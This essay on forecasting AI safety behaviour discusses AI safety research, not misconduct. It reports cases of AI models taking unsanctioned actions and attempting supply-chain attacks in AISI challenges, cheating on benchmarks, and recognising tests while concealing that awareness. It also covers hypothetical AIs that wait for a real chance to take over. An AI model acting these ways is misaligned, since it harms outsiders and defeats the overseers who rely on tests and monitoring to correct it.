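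Lower capability can't explain the fall. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model matched or beat Mythos 5 across the company's cybersecurity tests, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.2 is also better at finding software flaws, according to Kovacs.

Capability still matters, because a model has to be able to carry out an attack as well as inclined to try it. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, they mainly cited practical obstacles in their reasoning. The newer Anthropic models and OpenAI's two later models mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's rate of 0% is therefore less reassuring than Opus 5.5's 0%, since a more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might get past the obstacles.

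The inclination seems to depend more on how a company trains its models than on how capable they are. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much of the improvement comes from training, because the newer models may also be better at recognising tests. Either way, nobody could have predicted these rates from a curve of capability or loss.

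Even a single model's rate of forbidden actions depends on the test. Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in 21% of runs in the original AISI challenge and tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of AISI's simulations. The simulations began with a summary of failed attempts at the task, which may have made the model more likely to take a forbidden route.

### Bringing agents inside the measured regime

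Researchers found these failures by testing, so the failures don't prove that agentic behaviour is beyond measurement. Vaid produced a group effect on demand and then analysed it one sentence and one label at a time. AISI turned an unplanned incident into a repeatable simulation within about two months, and used it to test GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release, without any risk to real people. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the model attacked more often than its predecessors.

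Anthropic also cited the incidents in cybersecurity tests when it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low". Developers can therefore measure behaviour in agentic settings that earlier tests didn't cover, and the results can give them reason to be less confident than they were.

However, testers first have to think of the setting to test. AISI designed its July challenge to measure hacking skill, and learned about the misconduct when it investigated what the agents had done. In *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in this and similar incidents at AI companies. Models may also recognize a simulation. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may not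 be the rate on a live network.

Counts of past failures still need to come from the right setting, because a low rate across everything a model does can hide a high rate in the few situations where it could do damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The search found four, all of which the company already knew about. That is about one in 120 million, while Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about one in five of its runs in AISI's challenge. The two figures count somewhat different things, but most of the difference is probably because few of the transcripts gave the model an opportunity to break into a real system. Only 9.2 million showed enough signs of internet access to go to a second check, and few of those can have involved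 a hacking task with a route to real targets.

The July incident is unusual because a model had a real opportunity to harm a stranger, which safe tests leave out. It shows that researchers can sometimes learn from real opportunities as well as simulated ones, which is what people who expect smaller failures to come first hope for. Researchers could study this attack afterwards because it did no damage, but they might not have that chance after an attempt to take over the world.

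## Would a theory of training widen the range of trustworthy prediction?

If developers know why a pattern holds, they may be able to predict cases they can't test, because the reason for the pattern also determines where it stops holding.

A spring, for example, stretches in proportion to the force on it, a regularity called Hooke's law. Suppose somebody loads two springs with up to 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a kilogram, and both stretch by exactly 1 centimetre per newton. A line fitted to these measurements predicts that 20 newtons will stretch each spring by 20 centimetres. But one spring has an elastic limit of 10 newtons and the other a limit of 40. At 20 newtons, the stronger spring stretches as predicted, while the weaker one stretches further and doesn't return to its original length when unloaded.

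More measurements below 5 newtons would pin down the slope of the line more precisely, but the slope carries almost no information about the limit. Different steels are about equally stiff, even when one can withstand several times as much force as another. A light load pulls the atoms slightly apart and they spring back, but a heavy enough load makes layers of atoms slide past one another and stay there. Stiffness depends on the bonds between the atoms, while the force needed to start the sliding depends mostly on how the maker alloyed and treated the steel. Somebody who knows which steel a spring is made of can therefore work out the limit without overloading the spring.

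That knowledge also came from measurement, since engineers had to pull samples of the same steel until they failed. Understanding the mechanism lets them apply what they learned from destroying samples to a spring that must not fail. A theory of training would be useful for AI safety in the same way if researchers could use it to work out which lessons from failures in weak models apply to strong ones.

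### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues think that a theory of this kind is emerging, and they call it "learning mechanics". They give five lines of evidence:

1. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly, including deep networks in which every layer is linear.
2. Networks become easier to describe as their width or depth approaches infinity.
3. Some overall quantities in real networks follow simple laws, such as scaling laws.
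4. Theorists can separate the effects of training settings, such as the learning rate, from the rest of the process.
5. Very different networks often end up alike. For example, image generators with two different designs can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures.

The edge of stability is a good example of a theory that predicts where a trend will stop. Near the bottom of a valley in the error surface, each training step multiplies a network's distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh, where η is the step size and h is the curvature. If η is 0.1 and h is 15, the factor is −0.5, so the network jumps to the other side of the valley but lands half as far from the bottom. If h is 25, the factor is −1.5, and every jump takes the network further away. The jumps start to grow when h passes 2/η, which is 20 here. When researchers use all the training data for every step, the curvature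 of a typical network stops rising at about 2/η.

But the same calculation wrongly predicts that training will then diverge, while real networks hover near the limit and keep learning. Theorists explained this by adding the next term to their approximation, which showed that the jumping itself pushes the network toward flatter parts of the surface. So a theory can correctly predict where a pattern ends and still be wrong about what replaces it. Knowing the end point would still help developers, because they could stop there or continue more carefully.

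In "lazy" training, a network's weights hardly move, and fairly simple equations predict how well it will perform. In "rich" training, the weights change a lot and the network develops new internal features. Simon and colleagues compare lazy training to stretching a metal that springs back, and rich training to bending it permanently. In one experiment, researchers moved a small network from lazy to rich training by reducing one number, the multiplier on its output, from 30 to 0.1. Theorists therefore have some idea of when the simple equations apply. But most useful networks need to learn features, and the equations tend to overestimate how much data these networks need.

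Fine-tuning may be an exception, since there is some evidence that for language models it is close to lazy training. In lazy training, the effect of one example on the answer to another prompt depends on how similarly the network processed the two before training. That fits the finding that emergent misalignment is worse on prompts that the original model represented as close to the bad data. If the connection is real, developers might one day be able to calculate some of a dataset's side effects before training on it.

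The clearest practical result so far is a method for setting learning rates, based on the theory of infinitely wide networks. In a network set up the usual way, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider. The method keeps it nearly constant, so developers can find a good value on a small model and reuse it on a large one. The theory doesn't fully explain why this works so well at ordinary widths.

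Nobody has a comparable theory of scaling laws. Researchers can't reliably derive a realistic model's scaling exponent from its data and design. They have proposed several explanations for scaling laws, including the geometry of the data and a power law in how often different skills are useful, and these may imply different points at which improvement stops. For instance, if scaling laws arise because models learn a long list of skills from the most common to the rarest, improvement should stop when the list runs out. Until researchers know which explanation is right, they are extrapolating the trend without knowing where it should end.

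Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to include an explicit account of where it fails, taught along with the theory. They expect it to fail in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, and accept this in exchange for a simple description of the cases they care about.

### Chan's criticism

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the paper and found its case that there will be some theory more convincing than its case that the theory will be useful or broad. He argues that most of the work so far has explained already known results. The learning-rate method is the main exception, but he thinks people could also have found it by experiment or with a toy model. Engineers he spoke to said that academic theory of this kind had not helped them with large language models.

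Explaining known results has some value, as when metallurgists explained why springs obey Hooke's law long after the law was known. But researchers can fit an explanation to known facts, just as they can fit a curve, and it may still fail in a new case. The edge-of-stability calculation, for example, would have wrongly predicted what happens past the limit.

Chan's other criticism, which matters more for safety, is that learning mechanics doesn't aim to identify the algorithms a particular network has learned. Nobody could therefore use it to audit a network. Similarly, an engineer can use a theory of steel to predict when a sound spring should fail, but still has to inspect each spring for cracks.

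Simon and colleagues agree that other fields have to do that job. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability (the study of a network's internal mechanisms) to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology. Of the three, learning mechanics is the furthest from the question of whether an AI would seize power. Simon and colleagues hope it will help indirectly, by showing when the assumptions behind interpretability are true, such as the assumption that each concept in a network corresponds to a direction in its internal activity.

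### Can a theory of averages predict the tail?

Simon and colleagues favour average-case predictions partly because the guarantees of classical learning theory could not explain how well deep networks generalise. A worst-case bound has to cover contrived cases as well as ordinary ones, so it can be true but too loose to be useful. For example, a proof that a model misbehaves in at most 40% of conversations would not help a developer who needs to know whether the rate is one in a million.

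An accurate average has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't determine how often extreme cases occur. Suppose a theory correctly predicted both the average and the spread of some danger score across a model's replies, and that a reply causes harm only if its score is at least six standard deviations above the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, this happens about once in a billion replies. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which can have the same average and spread but has a heavier tail, it happens about once in 10,000 replies, or roughly 100,000 times as often.

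A theory could do better by predicting the whole distribution. The explanation of power laws in repeated attempts is a modest example. It showed when the pattern would break, but not how common the very lowest success rates were.

Even a correct distribution wouldn't be enough if someone is choosing the inputs. Attackers search for prompts that work instead of drawing them at random, and an AI that waits for a good opportunity also selects when to misbehave. A theory might help more by identifying which training choices make heavy tails likely. Developers could then avoid those choices without listing every bad input.

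### Predict, intervene, design

To widen the range of trustworthy prediction, a theory of training would have to explain how particular behaviours develop. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI researchers too often study only finished models and patch the problems they find. Safety training added as a patch can be brittle. People have got around it by asking a forbidden question in the past tense or in a language with little training data. Biderman and colleagues accept that companies often need quick fixes, but want researchers to find out why a behaviour develops during training.

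They measure progress by three abilities, each harder than the last. The first is to predict a property of a model before training finishes, and ideally before it starts. The second is to notice during training that the model is going wrong and correct it. The third is to choose a property in advance and design training that reliably produces it. They say prediction is now routine for loss, but not for safety-relevant behaviour.

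Memorisation is one of the more advanced areas. Researchers predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise text it saw late in training. Their first experiments showed no effect of order, but later work with better methods confirmed the prediction. Nobody can yet reliably predict which passages a large model will memorise. A partly trained version of the large model gives better predictions than a fully trained smaller model. This suggests that studying small models alone may miss rare dangerous behaviours in large ones.

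Intervention has also had some successes. Language models develop an internal representation of grammatical structure quite suddenly, and their grammatical abilities improve soon afterwards. Researchers changed when the representation appeared and confirmed that it helped cause the improvement. This is better evidence of a mechanism than two curves that change together, because many things change at around the same time in training.

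Designing training to produce a chosen result is much further behind. Suppose a developer wants an image generator's pictures of each profession to match the share of women who work in it. Matching that share in the training data isn't enough, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that produces the desired result. This target is far simpler than honesty, and anyone can check it by counting pictures.

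They also warn that a developer can forecast a property by fitting a curve, or produce it by trying enough settings, without understanding it. They would test an explanation by changing the inputs so that the proposed mechanism still works but rival shortcuts don't, then checking whether the model behaves as predicted. Moving the coin in CoinRun was a test of this kind.

### When a simpler solution wins

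*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes a more specific case for theory. Most alignment methods shape the data a model learns from, for example by adding good answers or human ratings. But two networks can do equally well on the same data while working differently inside, and then behave differently on new inputs. Developers therefore need to understand how data shapes a network's internal structure, and how that structure affects its behaviour on new inputs.

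The argument draws on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings can give the same behaviour. Suppose there are two solutions to a training problem. One is complicated and does what the developers want, while the other is simpler and slightly less accurate. Leaving out smaller terms, the theory gives the odds in favour of the simpler solution as

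n^k · e^(−nd)

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the extra loss per example from using the simpler solution, and k measures how much simpler it is. The first factor favours the simpler solution, while the second favours the more accurate one. The second always dominates with enough data, but the amount needed can be large. If k is 10 and d is 0.001, the theory favours the simpler solution until there are about 117,000 examples. If d is ten times smaller, that threshold rises to about 1.4 million. Training on data that perfectly describes the right behaviour could therefore still produce a model with a cruder version of it.

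The formula is more worrying if the two solutions differ only on dangerous inputs, which the training data leaves out. Then d is zero and the odds are n^k, so more data of the same kind makes the simpler solution more and more likely. Whether that is bad depends on which solution is simpler. "Follow instructions" might be simpler than "follow instructions until there is a real chance to take over", in which case the preference for simplicity would protect people. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are more pessimistic, because human values are full of exceptions and fine distinctions, and a solution that ignores them could be simpler.

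Their own evidence from neural networks shows that simplicity can help. In a study of small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) learning regression problems, training first moved toward a simple solution and later settled on a more complicated one that relied on memorisation. This order matches the formula, but here the simple solution was the one that worked on new problems.

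Most results in singular learning theory also concern Bayesian inference, an idealised form of learning that weighs every possible parameter setting against the data. Real training follows a single path and may not end at the setting that is most probable under the theory. The regression study suggests that real training and Bayesian inference can behave similarly, but studying regression is very different from studying a large language model's motives. Reinforcement learning adds a further difficulty because the model's actions affect the data it learns from.

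Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the history of steam engines to argue against relying on trial and error, which some people think will be enough because it has worked so far. Early builders of steam engines also got by on tinkering, until they raised the pressure and people died. Governments investigated, and engineers came to need thermodynamics to keep the engines safe. This history supports the value of theory under extreme conditions, but the accidents came first, and developers can't count on learning from an AI catastrophe in the same way. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also concede that the understanding needed for safety may be unattainable.

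### Does anyone have to know why a finding holds?

Yudkowsky and Soares also put a high value on theory. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that engineers occasionally succeed on the first try when they have strong predictive theories, and that AI developers have no such theories. Developers would have to rely on a theory of AI minds that nobody can fully test until an AI has a real chance to betray people. This would be like relying on a theory of steel's elastic limit without ever having overloaded a sample.

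Steinhardt is more hopeful because findings from simple systems often carry over to complex ones before anyone knows why. The phage group, the virus researchers in his comparison with biology, chose viruses because they were the simplest system available. The group's discoveries included restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at particular sequences and became the foundation of genetic engineering, though some other biologists had doubted that anything so simple could teach them much about complex organisms. Jacques Monod later studied the bacterium *E. coli* and worked out how genes regulate one another. The details differ in people, who have about 30 trillion cells rather than one, but the essentials hold.

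Steinhardt says it wasn't obvious to the sceptics at the time that this would work, though the shared ancestry of all living things can make it seem inevitable now. He thinks some mechanism always lies behind a finding that carries over, but that people often recognise the mechanism only in hindsight. He expects the same in deep learning.

He is right that a pattern can hold without anyone understanding it, as a spring follows Hooke's law whether or not its owner knows any metallurgy. Yudkowsky and Soares have therefore shown only that developers would have poor grounds for relying on good behaviour to carry over, not that it will fail to. But people remember the phage group because it succeeded, so it is a selected example. To estimate how often findings about simple organisms apply to people, we would also have to count the findings that didn't.

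Biologists could also check each finding in more complex organisms, and a wrong guess usually wasted only an experiment. AI developers can likewise test most findings on the next model. They can't safely test a finding about what an AI does when it has a real chance to take over, so they most need to know the mechanism in that case.

Steinhardt suggests a way to get part of that knowledge without a complete theory. He thinks networks generalise in one of a fairly small number of natural ways, including "do what people want" and "fool people", so a little information should be enough to pick out the right one. Developers can't get that information by rewarding or correcting the network's answers, because both generalisations produce answers that people approve of. He would instead look for it inside the network with better interpretability tools. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument implies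 that researchers could validate such tools only on models that can't yet take over, so using them on a stronger model would be another extrapolation.

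## What evidence would count for or against?

Predicting how a future AI will behave means extrapolating, whether from a fitted curve or from an interpretability tool that worked on weaker models. Companies already do this when they judge whether a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones. It also lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". To learn whether newer models will resemble earlier ones or change suddenly, researchers need tests for which the two possibilities predict different results.

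Take again the developer whose models tried a simulated escape half as often with each new generation. There are two hypotheses about what happens next:

- **The regularity holds.** When models get real chances, the curve still predicts how often they take them, to within a margin that the forecasters stated in advance, such as a factor of three.
- **The regularity breaks.** The curve works up to some threshold, such as a level of capability or a first real chance to take over. Beyond it, the true rate differs from the forecast by far more than the margin.

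Both hypotheses are about whether the curve holds, not whether the models are safe. A curve could hold and correctly predict an unacceptable number of escape attempts. A break can also be an improvement, as when Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked outsiders far less often than the trend predicted.

### How much is one result worth?

By Bayes' rule, a result multiplies the odds that the regularity holds by

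(chance of the result if the regularity holds) ÷ (chance of the result if it breaks)

Both hypotheses predict good behaviour below the threshold, so observing it there is weak evidence. A test across a smaller transition that resembles the dangerous one is more useful, because a regularity that is going to fail at the dangerous transition may well fail at the smaller one too. The table gives illustrative numbers.

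| Test | Chance of a clean result if the regularity holds | Chance if it breaks | Effect of a clean result on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test below the threshold | 95% | 90% | × 1.06 |
| Ten independent tests below the threshold | 60% | 35% | × 1.7 |
| One test across a smaller, similar transition | 90% | 30% | × 3 |

Starting from even odds, ten clean ordinary tests raise the probability that the regularity holds to 63%, while one clean result across the similar transition raises it to 75%. It would take about 20 ordinary tests to match that one result. A bad result across the transition would be even more informative, dividing the odds by seven. The ordinary tests add up this way only if they are independent. If ten of them all use the same model and style of scenario, together they may be worth little more than one.

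Biderman and colleagues complain that AI researchers describe finished models in great detail but rarely say beforehand what they expect a model to do. They contrast this with Darwin, who in 1862 saw an orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. The discovery was good evidence for his theory because people who didn't hold it had little reason to expect such an animal.

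The hypothesis that a regularity breaks is hard to test if nobody says where, because its supporters could move the threshold a little further each time the regularity holds. Suppose instead that they spread their belief evenly over the next ten generations of models, and that developers can safely test only the first six. If the regularity held in all six, that would rule out six of the ten possible thresholds and multiply the odds against a break by at most 2.5. More safe testing could not raise the odds further, because the other four thresholds are in generations that developers cannot safely test.

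The two sides will also disagree about the percentages. A pessimist may think the smaller transition is nothing like the real one, so a regularity that will later break has an 80% chance of surviving the smaller one. The clean result would then multiply the odds by only 1.1 instead of 3. Both sides should therefore write down their percentages before anyone runs the test, so that neither can decide afterwards that it expected the result all along.

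### Forecasting the next generation

Researchers could fit a trend in a safety measure across existing models and record a forecast for the next one, as Marin did for Delphi's loss. An accurate forecast would be evidence that the regularity holds, but usually weak evidence, because most new models differ little from the last. The evidence would be stronger if the new model could do something dangerous that its predecessors couldn't. A large error after several accurate forecasts would be evidence that the regularity had broken down.

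Wu and Wei's recorded forecasts for safety probes were a test of this kind, though only for the next size up in the same family. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered a new release. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with ones based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. In the comparable cases where the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for forecasts based on the prompts. Most of the largest errors in Williams and colleagues' forecasts came from differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

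OpenAI's researchers made these forecasts by running the finished new model, so the forecasts are a better test of the step from simulation to real use than of the step from one model generation to the next. The researchers had also updated their method after GPT-5.4's release, though before they looked at the results they were forecasting.

AISI has tried forecasting further ahead, and in May 2026 it set out how people's ability to oversee AI agents was likely to erode. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. AISI was right about the direction, but a forecast needs a number and a margin of error to help much in choosing between the two hypotheses.

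The blogger peralice wrote that models often keep cheating on a task even when it is obvious that they are being tested. This informal finding held for only four days. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that adding a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating by Anthropic's newly released Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The same sentence cut Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison uses a single environment that tempts models to cheat. Still, it looks like a small break of the kind pessimists expect, in which a pattern holds for several models and fails for the next.

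### Forecasting across a change of recipe

A harder test is to fit a trend in a safety measure using models trained one way, then record a forecast for the first model trained another way, such as with an added stage of reinforcement learning. If the forecast is accurate, the pattern doesn't depend on the details of one training method and is more likely to hold after other changes. If the forecast is wrong, the pattern may still be useful, but only for models trained the original way.

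Archit Manek, an independent researcher, made a similar comparison in hindsight. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined 15 models from four families, with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, and concluded that a model's ability to tell tests from real use grows with size along a power law. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), Manek used probes to check more sizes within single families. A probe scores 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

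In the Qwen 2.5 family, the score rose from 0.71 to 0.79 as models grew from 0.5 billion to 3 billion parameters, then fell to 0.69 at 7 billion. A curve fitted to the three smallest models would have given the wrong prediction for the next one. In the Gemma 2 family, the score fell with each increase in size, from 0.76 to 0.59.

The 2025 paper left out Qwen models because their results looked anomalous and other researchers had reported that the models might have been trained on benchmark questions. Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the benchmark used here. A model family that doesn't fit a law should count against it unless researchers gave a reason to exclude that family before seeing its results. But Manek didn't test the same Gemma models as the earlier paper, and all the models were small by current standards, so a law could still hold in some families.

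### From one agent to a group

Vaid's experiments with planted records suggest a rough forecast that researchers could publish and then test on a large network. Once cheating is common in a network where each agent sees six neighbours, nearly every agent will see at least three cheats. If those cheats are shown as accepted, about 94% of gpt-4.1 agents should end up cheating, compared with about two thirds of gpt-5.6-terra agents. Results near those figures would suggest that a group's behaviour follows from how its members respond to one another. Results far from them would suggest that groups behave in ways that tests of single agents don't predict, especially if the agents did something none had done alone, such as dividing up an attack so that each part looked harmless.

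### Practising on safe transitions

Carlsmith suggests studying how an AI handles unfamiliar but safe situations that resemble the move to dangerous ones. In his example, developers train an AI not to press a button that would give it more computing power and make its tasks much easier. The AI always has access to the button, but during training it never meets a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. The developers want to know whether it will press the button when it first meets one.

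To find out, they also leave fans of other teams, such as the Jets and the Patriots, out of the training. If the AI doesn't press the button the first time it meets each of these groups, there is no special reason to expect trouble with Dolphins fans. The button would give the AI extra power, which helps with almost any goal, so the AI always has a reason to press it.

Football teams are much alike, though, and Carlsmith concedes that gaining real power may introduce something that no safe transition contains. A more informative test would keep some of the features that make power dangerous out of training. For instance, developers could leave out every task in which the AI has administrator access or has reason to think that nobody will review its work, and then observe how it behaves when it first meets such a task. Good behaviour across several such transitions would favour the view that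 the regularity holds. If behaviour got worse as the transitions came to resemble real power more closely, that would be evidence that the regularity breaks down.

Some experiments from 2026 already have this form, with mixed results. The training methods that Anthropic's automated researchers found carried over to unseen benchmarks. OpenAI's documents about well-behaved AIs improved answers to questions but not behaviour in agentic tests.

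Carlsmith's proposal assumes that developers have already dealt with deception, because a clean result on the practice test is weaker evidence if the AI might be deceptive. Suppose that when a regularity breaks, the AI is equally likely to have been confused by something new or to have been waiting for a real chance to misbehave. A confused AI passes the practice test 30% of the time, but a waiting AI always passes. A regularity that will break therefore gives a clean result 65% of the time, so a clean result multiplies the odds that the regularity will hold by 1.4, instead of by 3 if confusion were the only cause. Repeating the test wouldn't help, because the waiting AI would pass every time.

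He would also avoid making an AI more capable at the same time as giving it dangerous options, because he expects new capabilities to change its psychology less predictably than new options do. If developers make the two changes separately, they can test the more capable version while its options are still safe.

### When a model recognises the test

The main confound is that models often recognise tests. In one pre-release test, AISI found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI results in which the earlier Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Recognition weakens the evidence from good behaviour in staged scenarios,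 especially fake chances to escape, and from Carlsmith's practice transitions if the AI can guess their purpose. It weakens the evidence from misbehaviour much less, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Recognition also has little effect on forecasts of loss or on rates measured in real use.

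How much recognizing a test matters depends on whether it changes what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits in which Anthropic looked inside its models for signs of such changes. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

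OpenAI measured a related gap directly in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared how agents dealt with warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what the evaluation was for moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. That may help explain the result for Fable 5.2, since the added sentence described the benchmark as a measure of the model's behaviour.

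These results count against the simple story that models behave well only when they think someone is testing them. They also show that a rate measured in a test can differ from the rate in everyday use. In this case, the test made the models look worse than they were in everyday use. But the results can't rule out a model that behaves well in everyday use while waiting for a rare opportunity to misbehave.

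### What would change people's minds?

Barak asked the pessimists whether any evidence from current AIs would change how likely they think it is that AIs will seem perfectly helpful until they can take over.

One commenter replied that models would need to get close to zero failures on safety-related tasks within their abilities. They would almost never refuse a proper request, answer one they should refuse, delete a whole codebase or lie in their written reasoning. Alternatively, the commenter said, people would need to understand completely how GPT-2 Small works. That 2019 language model has about 124 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. Such successes would shift the commenter's view substantially, though they probably wouldn't reverse it.

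How much a near-zero failure rate should count depends on how developers achieve it. Another commenter warned that people who aim for zero will treat every fall in the rate as progress, even if the remaining failures are just harder to detect. Both hypotheses predict low rates if developers train a model against the tests, so low rates on tests not used in training would be better evidence. Understanding GPT-2 Small would be a different kind of evidence, because researchers could check what produces its behaviour instead of inferring it from the outputs. They would still have to show that their methods work on much larger models.

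A third, familiar reply was that any monitoring gets its final test only when an AI really can take over. This is a good reason to think no earlier result could settle the question, but earlier results could still make one answer more likely. Anyone who thinks good behaviour today is no evidence about that final test should think the same of bad behaviour today.

Carlsmith accuses many people who worry about alignment of breaking this rule by treating episodes such as "Sydney", the Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023, as evidence that alignment is hard, without treating the scarcity of such episodes as evidence that it is easy. He allows that someone may use the episodes only as illustrations and claim to learn nothing from either the episodes or their scarcity.

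Good and bad outcomes needn't count equally as evidence. Suppose a pessimistic view predicts a serious incident in 30% of model releases and an optimistic one predicts it in 10%. One incident multiplies the odds in favour of the pessimistic view by 3. A release without an incident multiplies the odds in favour of the optimistic view by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, so it takes between four and five such releases to offset one incident. Somebody who counts only the incidents will become steadily more pessimistic even if the optimistic view is right.

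Carlsmith hasn't yet seen an AI go rogue in pursuit of strange long-term goals of its own, which he would find especially worrying. He thinks that when models have sought power so far, they have mostly done so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task or being helpful, but he says this could change fast. A clear case of an AI going rogue for strange goals of its own would count against his relative optimism.

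Barak also expects failures to grow in size before any catastrophe. If a model carried out a major act of sabotage and its predecessors had shown nothing similar, that would be strong evidence against his view. Gradually growing failures would be weaker evidence for it, because many pessimists expect those too.
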